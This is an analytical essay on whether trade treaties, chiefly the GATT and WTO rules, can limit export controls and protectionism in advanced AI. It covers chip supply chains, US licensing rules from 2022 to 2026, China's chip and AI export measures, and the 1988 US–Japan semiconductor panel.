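# Can Trade Treaties Prevent Export Controls and Protectionism in Advanced AI?

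## What is traded in AI and what trade treaties promise

In a trade treaty, states promise one another to limit barriers to trade. The most important is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries negotiated in 1947 and which is now one of the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) strains such promises because many governments think it vital to both their economies and their armed forces, and some of them restrict trade in what goes into making it. Some of these restrictions are export controls, which forbid selling or transferring an item or technology abroad or require a government licence for it. Others are protectionist, meaning that they shield or favour domestic producers against foreign ones. How far treaties can prevent either depends on what crosses borders in the making of AI and on what the treaties promise.

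### The supply chain, from minerals to running models

There is no agreement on what the AI supply chain includes. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, counts every physical and virtual resource used to develop and deploy a model, and urges the US government to specify which parts it means. For trade purposes, it is enough to divide the chain into six stages.

The AI supply chain starts with minerals. Data centres need minerals such as silicon for processors and memory, aluminium for server racks and gallium for power converters, according to the International Energy Agency, as reported by Axios in *AI development's other challenge besides power* (2025). China makes nearly all the world's primary gallium and refines an estimated 60 percent of its germanium, which high-performance chips also require (FP Analytics, 2025). China's dominance in gallium has little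 to do with geology, since gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, which are common. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the supply chain, argues that the near-monopoly arose in refining, where policy can change it.

The next stage is chipmaking equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists four leading makers of the other tools, which are used for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection: the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

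Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its chips but has Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) make them. TSMC also does most of the "advanced packaging" that joins a processor to its memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Finished chips go into data centres, whose owners often rent out computing capacity over a network. A customer in another country can use a chip this way without it ever crossing a border. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) moved to restrict this practice, known as remote access, in November.

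All this computing produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and are enough to run it. Weights are a file, which a developer can either publish or keep while selling access to the running model. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs, as National Law Review explained in *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so the developer or its government can cut a customer off. The leading Chinese models can be downloaded. One of them, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led a ranking of open models in April 2026, according to Rohozinski in *Sovereignty by Download*. No government can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Governments can still restrict access to models that developers keep, and in June 2026 the US government for the first time treated providing access to a model as an export, as Mondaq reported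 in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

To compare the stages, Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard tool of antitrust authorities. One squares each supplier's share of the market, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

A single supplier scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

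| Stage | Largest supplier | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| AI chip supply | Nvidia (United States) | 86% | – |
| Leading-edge chip manufacturing | Taiwan | 92% | – |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms | about 57% | 4,174 |
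| Cloud computing | three American firms | 63% together | 1,410 |
| Use of leading models | largest firm | 19% | about 1,150 |

The figure for Taiwan's share of manufacturing comes from a 2021 source and may be out of date. The bottom row also slightly overstates competition in the market for models, because the strong competition among firms does not extend to countries. American and Chinese organisations released 147 of the 164 leading models in Akimitsu's data for 2025.

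A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that their government can cut other countries off. China holds one in minerals, the Netherlands in lithography, Taiwan in manufacturing and the United States in chip design. No country holds them all, so each is vulnerable to the others.

What they have to fear is mostly lost supply, and hardly at all a higher price. Akimitsu derives this from a simple result: when an input gets one percent dearer, the cost of the product rises by one percent times the input's share of that cost. Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price would then add a tenth of one percent. But a manufacturer who cannot get gallium at all cannot make the chip. (The argument works only for minor inputs. AI chips are a large part of what a data centre costs, and there the price matters a good deal.)

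### Export controls, protectionism and "AI nationalism"

An export control acts on the seller, while protectionism usually acts on the buyer and takes several forms. A tariff taxes imports, which makes foreign goods more expensive. A subsidy with a local-content condition pays a firm only if it uses domestic inputs. Governments also impose local-content rules without a subsidy. Firms that build chip factories in China, for example, must show that at least half their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, as The Decoder reported in *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. A purchasing ban goes further and bars a firm or public body from buying foreign products at all. Document 79, a Chinese directive of 2022, comes close to such a ban by requiring state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in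 their information systems by 2027 (Aaronson, 2025, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*).

Export controls do not always serve security, and purchasing bans do not always serve domestic industry. US policy on the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip at the start of 2026, shows how industrial aims can affect export controls. The United States has restricted sales of high-end chips to China since 2022, officially to keep them from military and surveillance uses. In January 2026 it approved the H200 for sale there, subject to conditions and a 25 percent fee for the US government. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended such exports on industrial grounds, arguing that they would discourage Chinese competitors.

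Chinese firms had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips at about $27,000 each. Chinese officials then told customs agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and told technology companies not to buy it unless they had to. The officials gave no reasons, according to the Reuters reporting in Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*, and it is impossible to tell from the measure itself which of several purposes mattered most. The curb saves customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. It also keeps Chinese AI from depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, which a defence ministry would call security. It may also have been meant as leverage in negotiations, since President Trump was due in Beijing that April. Officials also considered a compromise that would have served both industry and independence, under which anyone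 who bought H200s would have to buy a set percentage of domestic chips.

The argument has not become any clearer since. In November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). Days later, Deccan Chronicle reported that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

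Aaronson, a scholar of digital trade at George Washington University, classifies policies by their effects on foreigners, which avoids some of the guessing about motives. Other writers use the term "AI sovereignty" for a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI. Aaronson prefers "AI nationalism", and she distinguishes policies that promote AI at home, such as research funding, from policies that make it harder for foreign firms to develop or sell AI, whether or not anyone intended that. She mainly uses "AI nationalism" for the second kind, though her article sometimes uses it for nation-first policy in general.

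In practice, she judges a policy by whether it shuts foreigners out. Japan's shared data pools do not, since foreign companies may join them. The European Union reserves its "AI factories", centres with publicly funded supercomputers, for European entities, so they may distort trade even though that is not their purpose. Her most extreme example is the American effort to deny China chips, data and capital together. She suggests that this might be called a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, the economists' term for one that benefits a country at the expense of others.

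She admits that her cases are selective and incomplete, and she does not measure how much trade any of these policies diverted. A lawyer faces a further difficulty, because governments may shut foreigners out in some ways without breaking any promise they have made.

### What governments promise in a trade treaty

Governments make these promises in exchange for promises from other governments. The GATT's signatories wanted "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements" (preamble, *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, 1986). Each gives up some protection at home to win customers abroad. The WTO Secretariat identifies four central rules in its public guide, *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*.

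The most-favoured-nation rule in Article I requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives any country. If Brazil halved its duty on memory chips from South Korea, it would immediately have to do the same for Japanese and American chips, without asking for anything in return. The rule covers the formalities of exporting as well as importing, so it is also relevant to licences that a seller needs for some destinations but not others.

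A tariff binding is a promise not to raise an import tax above a stated rate. Each member records its bindings in a schedule. A country that has bound its duty on servers at 10 percent but charges 4 percent can raise the duty to 10 percent without breaking its promise.

National treatment, in Article III of the GATT, requires a member to treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones once they have crossed the border and the duty has been paid. The member also may not require firms to get a set proportion of a product from domestic sources. Two large exceptions are goods that government agencies buy for their own use and subsidies that go only to domestic producers. A policy that fails Aaronson's test can therefore still comply with Article III.

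Article XI bans quantitative restrictions on both exports and imports. These are prohibitions, quotas and restrictive licences, as opposed to taxes. The drafters preferred taxes because a buyer who badly wants the goods can still get them by paying the tax, whereas a prohibition stops the sale whatever the buyer would pay. For an input like gallium, where the danger is lost supply, this ban matters more than a cap on import duties, which doesn't help a factory that cannot find a seller.

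These rules apply to goods, while services fall under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), where members' commitments vary more. Each member lists the sectors it opens to foreign suppliers and how far, and some also list exemptions from the most-favoured-nation rule. Minerals, machines and chips are plainly goods. Rented computing and access to a running model look like services, but a downloaded file of model weights is harder to classify.

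All these promises have exceptions. A member may, for instance, temporarily restrict exports to relieve a critical shortage at home, or depart from the rules to protect its essential security interests, which is the obvious defence for a control on AI chips. A member that believes another has broken a promise without such an excuse can start a dispute. A panel of experts rules first, and the loser may appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

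Treaties also differ in whom they bind. The GATT and the GATS are multilateral and bind every WTO member. Under Article II of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a plurilateral agreement, such as the one on government procurement, binds only the members that accept it and gives the others neither rights nor duties. Two WTO members that conclude a bilateral agreement still owe most-favoured-nation treatment to every other member, so if they want to keep their tariff cuts to themselves, they must free "substantially all" the trade between them. Alayande and Turobov (2024) argue in *Technological progress and the new industrial policy* that governments have nonetheless been moving towards small agreements on AI and semiconductors, partly because the large institutions are deadlocked and partly because two or three governments can act quickly.

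### What "prevent" can mean

A treaty might be said to prevent an export control in any of five senses. It may forbid the control, making it unlawful to adopt, whether or not the government complies. It may deter the control, so that a government that would have adopted it decides not to because it expects a complaint, retaliation or a loss of trust. It may shorten the control, so that the government lifts it after one year instead of five. It may narrow the control to fewer products or fewer countries, or lead to exemptions for civilian buyers. Or it may only attach a consequence to the control, in which case the government keeps it and either compensates its trading partners or loses concessions they had granted.

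A treaty may forbid a control without deterring it, and two governments may shorten their controls under an agreement that no court could enforce. Judging what a treaty forbids also takes different evidence from judging what it achieves. Lawyers can determine whether a treaty forbids a measure by reading its text and past rulings. Showing that a treaty deterred, shortened or narrowed a control requires knowing what the government would have done without the treaty, and governments seldom record the restrictions they decide not to impose.

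## Identifying the restriction: the main measures and what they are for

Before asking whether a treaty restrains a measure, an adviser has to describe the measure. Six facts are usually enough: the item restricted, the threshold at which the restriction begins, the destinations covered, the people and firms exempted, the government's stated reason, and the expiry date. A measure's label can be misleading, as with the US rule on "remote access" of November 2026, which works mostly by restricting shipments of chips. The text of the law can also be misleading, since for eighteen months the US export regulations contained a worldwide licensing system that officials had said they would not enforce.

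### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, began requiring licences to send China advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. It said it wanted to keep the technology from China's armed forces, and gave the same reason when it tightened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Neither rule had an expiry date.

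The 2022 rule set its threshold partly by interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a designer could get under the limit by slowing the connection and leaving the processor as fast as before. A tighter rule, announced on 17 October 2023 and in force from 17 November, used performance density instead, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Performance density is computing power divided by the area of the chip, and a designer can lower it only by making the chip less powerful or larger.

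Computing power itself has a regulatory unit, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. A chip that performs 500 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores 15,832.

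The 2023 rule also extended licensing to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through intermediaries. It applied to Chinese companies abroad as well, so a firm headquartered in China needs a licence even for chips it installs in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that the bureau reminded exporters of this requirement on 31 May 2026.

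These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with US technology, and non-American companies can be penalised for breaking it. In June 2026 the German firm Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software without a US licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

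### The diffusion rule and its abandonment

The Biden administration's last chip rule went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement country by country. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. The remaining countries formed a middle tier, each with a cap on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to Allied rationing in the First World War, and names India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the middle-tier countries. Small orders were exempt, with each buyer allowed to import up to 26.9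 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, unless the developer had published them. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten thousand of them would need nearly four months at full speed to reach the threshold.

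Much of the trouble with the rule came from its treatment of allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the exempt list, so Poland, a NATO ally, faced a cap that neighbouring Germany did not. The European Commission complained of a downgrade to "second-tier status", while Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits would send customers to Chinese suppliers, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Until then, the published regulations included a measure that no exporter had to obey. The older controls of 2022 and 2023 still applied, which anyone relying only on the announcement might have missed.

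### Chips for a fee, and a tariff to match

The same administration then loosened the controls on China. Until January 2026, applications to sell the H200 to China faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review from 15 January, for the H200 and chips of similar performance. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chip and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. Sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

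Screening and testing serve security, while the conditions on supply mainly benefit American chip buyers, including the AI companies that compete with China's. The government also takes 25 percent of each sale, or about $6,750 per chip at the reported price. That would have come to about $13.5 billion on the two million chips that Chinese firms had ordered.

An export fee of this kind is legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. An import tariff can avoid this problem. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised import tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds alongside the new licensing policy. Since the chips come from Taiwan and need testing in an American laboratory, they must enter the United States before going to China, and customs can charge the duty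 then.

The tariff on these chips is therefore narrower than it may sound. The government's wider plans for chip tariffs are based on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed semiconductors among the 13 groups of products that were subjects of Section 232 investigations, along with timber, trucks and medical products. The US government thus cites national security as a reason to restrict chip imports as well as chip exports.

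### The order on Mythos and Fable

The June 2026 order on AI models had no performance threshold. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before providing either of its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. That covered customers in every country, allied or not, and foreign nationals inside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe in *Sovereign by necessity* how Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones and switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to negotiate guarantees.

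The government's official reason for the order was national security. The models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software reportedly prompted it. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, eighteen days after imposing them. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity.

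The diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights, a file that a customer might take away, whereas the June order applied to the use of a model that stayed on Anthropic's own computers. The order was also a direction to a single company, so an adviser may find no general regulation to read.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese firms that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 16 November 2026 with a licence requirement on the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP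 (total processing performance) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The limit is low. The first count in the table comes from the National Law Review, and the second is the diffusion rule's allowance for small orders divided by the same chip scores.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips that exceed the 2026 threshold | Chips a buyer could import in a year under the 2025 allowance |
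|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1,699 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 747 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 498 |

The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure measures the capacity that restricted customers use, while the 2025 figure measured shipments. An operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two sites, because the rule adds up the capacity used at data centres that share work over a network.

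This rule depends heavily on the supplier's "knowledge". The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not tell, the law presumes that the supplier knew. The rule also covers customers acting for someone else, such as a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one. After delivery, an operator that starts to serve Chinese companies on this scale needs its own licence, even if it had no part in importing the hardware.

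A separate requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely smuggling routes. Chips going to these countries need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the supplier files a monthly report. Chips for the UAE also need a licence, except in transactions involving only entities that the US government has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

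The exemption for American companies does not extend to the worldwide data-centre control, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, although press reports before the release had predicted that it would. The rule does not by its terms stop a Chinese company from renting chips in data centres inside the United States, because those chips have never left the country. It also exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for shoppers and social media users. However, the rule's preamble gives operators of such systems only 90 days before they need a licence, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises clients to clear up this inconsistency before they rely on the exemption.

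The rule takes effect on 19 November 2026, the date the Bureau of Industry and Security gives for its publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. An Associated Press story carried by Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, instead reported that it took effect immediately on 16 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule is interim but has no expiry date, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January.

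The bureau also maintains that part of this was already law, because the 2023 controls always required a licence for chips sent to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. Many lawyers had reasonably understood otherwise, since the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity did not fall under the export regulations. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has authority for the whole rule without that bill. An American court might therefore strike down parts of the measure before any trade tribunal considers them.

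### China's ban on foreign chips and its draft export list

China restricts imports as well as exports. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The guidance covers AI chips of any performance level and excludes every foreign supplier. Its other details are harder to establish, because Reuters relied on unnamed sources and Beijing had not published the guidance. A foreign government that wanted to complain would therefore first have to show what the measure was.

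China already licenses exports of minerals that chipmakers need, and on 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In that respect, the draft is the opposite of the American order on Mythos and Fable. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and further open-source exports would get simplified licensing. These provisions matter a good deal because many Chinese developers publish their weights.

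The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The list is a draft and could change. Until a final version replaces it, however, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Telling security from protection

Governments rarely call their own measures protectionist, so a stated reason is only a starting point for working out what a measure is for. Four signs are more informative, though each can mislead.

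One sign of a measure's purpose is whether it covers allies. There is little security reason to treat a military ally like an adversary, while a protectionist measure usually hits all foreign competitors. Another sign is whether payment lifts the ban, since a fee doesn't make a chip less useful to a hostile army. A third is whether domestic producers gain. They normally lose customers under export controls, so a government that imposes controls over their objections probably has some aim other than protecting them. The last is whether a narrower measure would work. If a ban on sales to military laboratories would meet the stated danger, a ban on sales to everyone needs a further explanation.

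The fee on H200 sales seems to undermine the security case for the earlier restriction, since charging $6,750 per chip would not make chips that were too dangerous for China in December safe in January. But the government may have decided that the danger was now acceptable, perhaps because Nvidia had better chips, and then charged for permission because it could. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", which is an industrial argument, though many in Washington would also call it strategic. The fee is better evidence about the control that the government relaxed than about those it kept, and it does little to explain why Nvidia's most advanced chips remained off limits to China, with or without a fee.

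The purpose of the November rule is harder to identify. Nvidia lobbied against it, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), which counts against the view that it was meant to protect American chipmakers. It is more plausible that the rule was meant to protect American cloud companies, because a Malaysian operator now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import by filing a monthly report. According to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, Lutnick had told Congress in 2025 that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data centre operator", a condition that would guarantee American firms the business.

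There is a reasonable security justification for treating American and Malaysian operators differently. The US government can audit and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one, and American operators abroad still need a licence if they serve Chinese companies above the threshold. A narrower measure could let Malaysian operators file the same monthly reports. Whether that would be enough depends on how well Malaysia polices its data centres, which can't be determined from the rule.

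The treatment of allies does not show whether the controls are protectionist either. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States and faces the new licence requirement. That might suggest protection, but it could also be meant to stop smuggling, since smugglers do not avoid a country because it is an ally. The UAE got better terms in July 2026, when the Commerce Department approved its government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The department noted in the same announcement that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to invest in American AI infrastructure, which resembles payment for the approval. But it also cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to prevent diversion, and outsiders cannot tell which of these considerations decided the matter.

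China's data-centre ban looks the most protectionist of the three. Huawei and other domestic chipmakers gain directly, and the ban covers any project that receives state money, even a purely civilian one. China could have chosen a less restrictive rule, such as the domestic purchase quota its officials considered for the H200. Testing whether the measure spares allies is nearly useless here, because almost all the foreign AI chips that matter are American, so a ban on all foreign chips affects much the same companies as a ban on a rival's chips would.

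Still, the security case for the H200 curb applies here too. To survive a cut-off, the country needs its own chipmakers, and those chipmakers need customers. Helping Huawei would therefore be part of a security policy as well as an industrial one, so Huawei's gain does not show which aim came first.

The test of whether a narrower measure would work also has a weakness, because the government chooses how to define the danger, and a broader definition makes a broader measure appear necessary. If the United States says it wants to keep AI chips out of Chinese weapons programmes, it could exempt hospitals and car makers. But if its stated aim is to slow Chinese AI as a whole, because hospitals and armies can use the same model, almost any exemption could undermine that aim.

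The November rule may not have a single aim. The Commerce Department announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for a department to make about its own regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised Commerce for acting too late against a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. Trump left the same day for Asia, where he was to meet Xi Jinping.

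## Checking whether a treaty obligation covers the restriction

Once an adviser knows what a measure does, the next step is to identify the treaty obligation it may breach. A government that complains to the WTO must name the provision it believes the measure breaches, and the defending government needs an exception only if there is a breach. The complainant does not have to prove lost sales. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) explains that WTO law presumes that a breach does harm, and that a government can challenge a rule as written, before any official has refused a licence under it.

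### Bans, quotas and licences

Article XI is the obvious provision to use against an export control. The complainant has to show that a government measure prohibits or restricts exports of a product to another member, and that the measure is not a duty, tax or other charge. The article covers restrictions made through quotas, licences or "other measures".

Article XI exempts charges, so a government may tax exports as heavily as it likes unless it has separately promised not to, as China did for most products when it joined the WTO. If the United States had taken its 25 percent of H200 sales as an export tax, Article XI would have allowed it. The exemption does not cover the condition that sales to China stay below half of American sales, because that condition is a quota.

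Most controls on AI goods are licensing requirements. In a 1999 case about Indian import restrictions, a panel held that a discretionary licence is inherently a restriction because officials may refuse it, whereas an automatic licence is not a restriction. An earlier panel counted an import licence as automatic if officials issued it within five working days. Licences subject to a presumption of denial or case-by-case review are plainly not automatic by that standard.

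No panel has yet applied this reasoning to a licence adopted for security reasons, and Jaffe considers the outcome a close call. The United States could argue that Article XI was aimed at quotas, so "export licences" means only licences that share out a quota. It could also cite a panel ruling on Chinese raw materials, which held that a licence that merely carries out a restriction permitted elsewhere in the treaty is not a further breach, provided officials do not have undefined discretion to refuse it.

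The arguments that Article XI covers security controls are stronger. The raw materials ruling helps only a government that already has a valid exception. And in 2012 WTO members agreed to notify "all" their quantitative restrictions, including non-automatic licences, with a legal justification for each. The WTO's guide to the practice lists the security exception among the possible justifications, which would make little sense if security controls fell outside Article XI.

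Governments have adopted such measures despite treaty coverage. The number of quantitative restrictions on AI-related goods rose from 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024, according to WTO figures published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership. Part of the rise may be due to better reporting under the 2012 decision.

### The chip agreement of 1986 and the panel of 1988

The closest precedent is the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 2 September 1986. Japan's computer chip exports had overtaken America's in 1981, and in 1985 American firms accused Japanese firms of dumping, which means selling abroad at less than fair value, and accused Japan of keeping foreign chips out. To settle the dispute, the United States suspended its anti-dumping cases, and Japan promised to encourage purchases of foreign chips and to monitor the costs and export prices of its own.

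The monitoring also covered exports to other countries, so the two governments settled their dispute partly at the expense of countries that had not signed the agreement. The European Economic Community believed the monitoring extended this far because the agreement had raised chip prices in the United States, and American computer makers would have been at a disadvantage if their European competitors could still buy chips at lower prices.

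Japan set no minimum price by law, but its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) monitored export prices through the licences it already required for COCOM, the Western committee that kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Exporters had to report their prices or face a fine or up to six months in prison, and officials examined them before granting a licence. In January 1987 MITI cut the value above which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen. Applications nearly doubled and some took months. The ministry also issued quarterly demand forecasts, pressed manufacturers to keep production in line with them, and made repeated, non-binding requests that companies not export below cost.

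In *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), Japan argued that its companies were restraining themselves, which Article XI of GATT does not forbid. The GATT panel rejected this argument. Article XI refers to "measures", not laws, so a non-binding request can breach it. The panel required that firms have sufficient incentives to comply and that the restriction depend essentially on government action. The second condition was easy to prove because Japan had assured Washington in writing that it had used "administrative guidance" to cut production and had made its licensing more stringent.

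The panel also held that licence delays of up to three months broke Article XI, although Japan had never refused a licence because of the price. These licences did not allocate a quota, which counts against the narrow reading of "export licences". But the Europeans had asked the panel to examine only the delays that price monitoring added to the COCOM controls, not the controls themselves, so the ruling leaves open whether a licence that serves security alone would break Article XI.

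The Europeans also claimed that Japan's promise to buy more foreign chips was really a promise to buy American ones. The claim failed, as the panel found no evidence for it in the published agreement or the trade figures. A complainant can use only the documents it can get, and this agreement also had a secret side letter. The letter mentioned a goal of about 20 percent of the Japanese market, though for foreign chips in general.

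Japan was under pressure from both the United States and Europe. When the GATT Council agreed to set up the panel in April 1987, the United States was threatening tariffs because Japan had allegedly not carried out the agreement (Raghavan 1987, *GATT Panel to Look Into U.S.-Japan Chips Agreement*). After the ruling, a MITI official called it "almost impossible" to find a solution between the Americans and the Europeans (Los Angeles Times, *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*). Japan nevertheless changed its system. In March 1989 it told the GATT Council that it would collect prices only after export, abolish the forecasting committee and keep its requests to companies separate from export control (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). Japan and the United States renewed the bilateral agreement in 1991 with looser monitoring.

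The 1988 ruling matters most for AI where governments act informally. If China's curb on the H200 rests on private instructions to customs agents and companies, as reported, the lack of a published ban would not help China's case.

### Equal treatment and fair administration

Under Article I, the complainant has to show that a government gives some advantage to a product bound for one country and denies it to a like product bound for a WTO member. American chip controls, as written, seem to do this. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence to send a small batch of advanced chips to Malaysia but not to Germany.

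Even so, no panel has ruled on whether an export control breaks Article I. When Czechoslovakia raised the question in 1949, the other parties turned directly to the security exception. South Korea complained in 2019 that Japan had denied it the bulk licences that other countries could still get for three chipmaking materials, then withdrew the case in 2023. The United States, the European Union and Japan did not invoke Article I in their successful case against China's rare earths quotas, which Jaffe also takes as a sign that the Article I argument is weak. That inference is doubtful because the quotas applied to exports to every country, so there was no unequal treatment to challenge.

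Another explanation for the lack of rulings is that panels, including the 1988 one, have declined to consider Article I after finding a breach of Article XI. Article I also does little to help a government that wants the chips, because the United States could comply by requiring a licence for Germany too.

Article X requires members to publish trade rules of general application promptly and to administer them in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way. China has invoked it against the American chip controls, alleging that the US government told certain companies to apply for licences before publishing the rule that required them. China's own guidance on data-centre chips, if still unpublished, is open to a similar complaint. An order addressed to one company, such as the one on Anthropic's models, may fall outside Article X because it is not a rule of general application. Winning such a case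 would achieve little, because a government can publish a restriction and keep it.

### Tariffs and the Information Technology Agreement

Article II is the easiest obligation to test. The complainant looks up the product's bound rate in the other member's schedule and shows that customs charges more.

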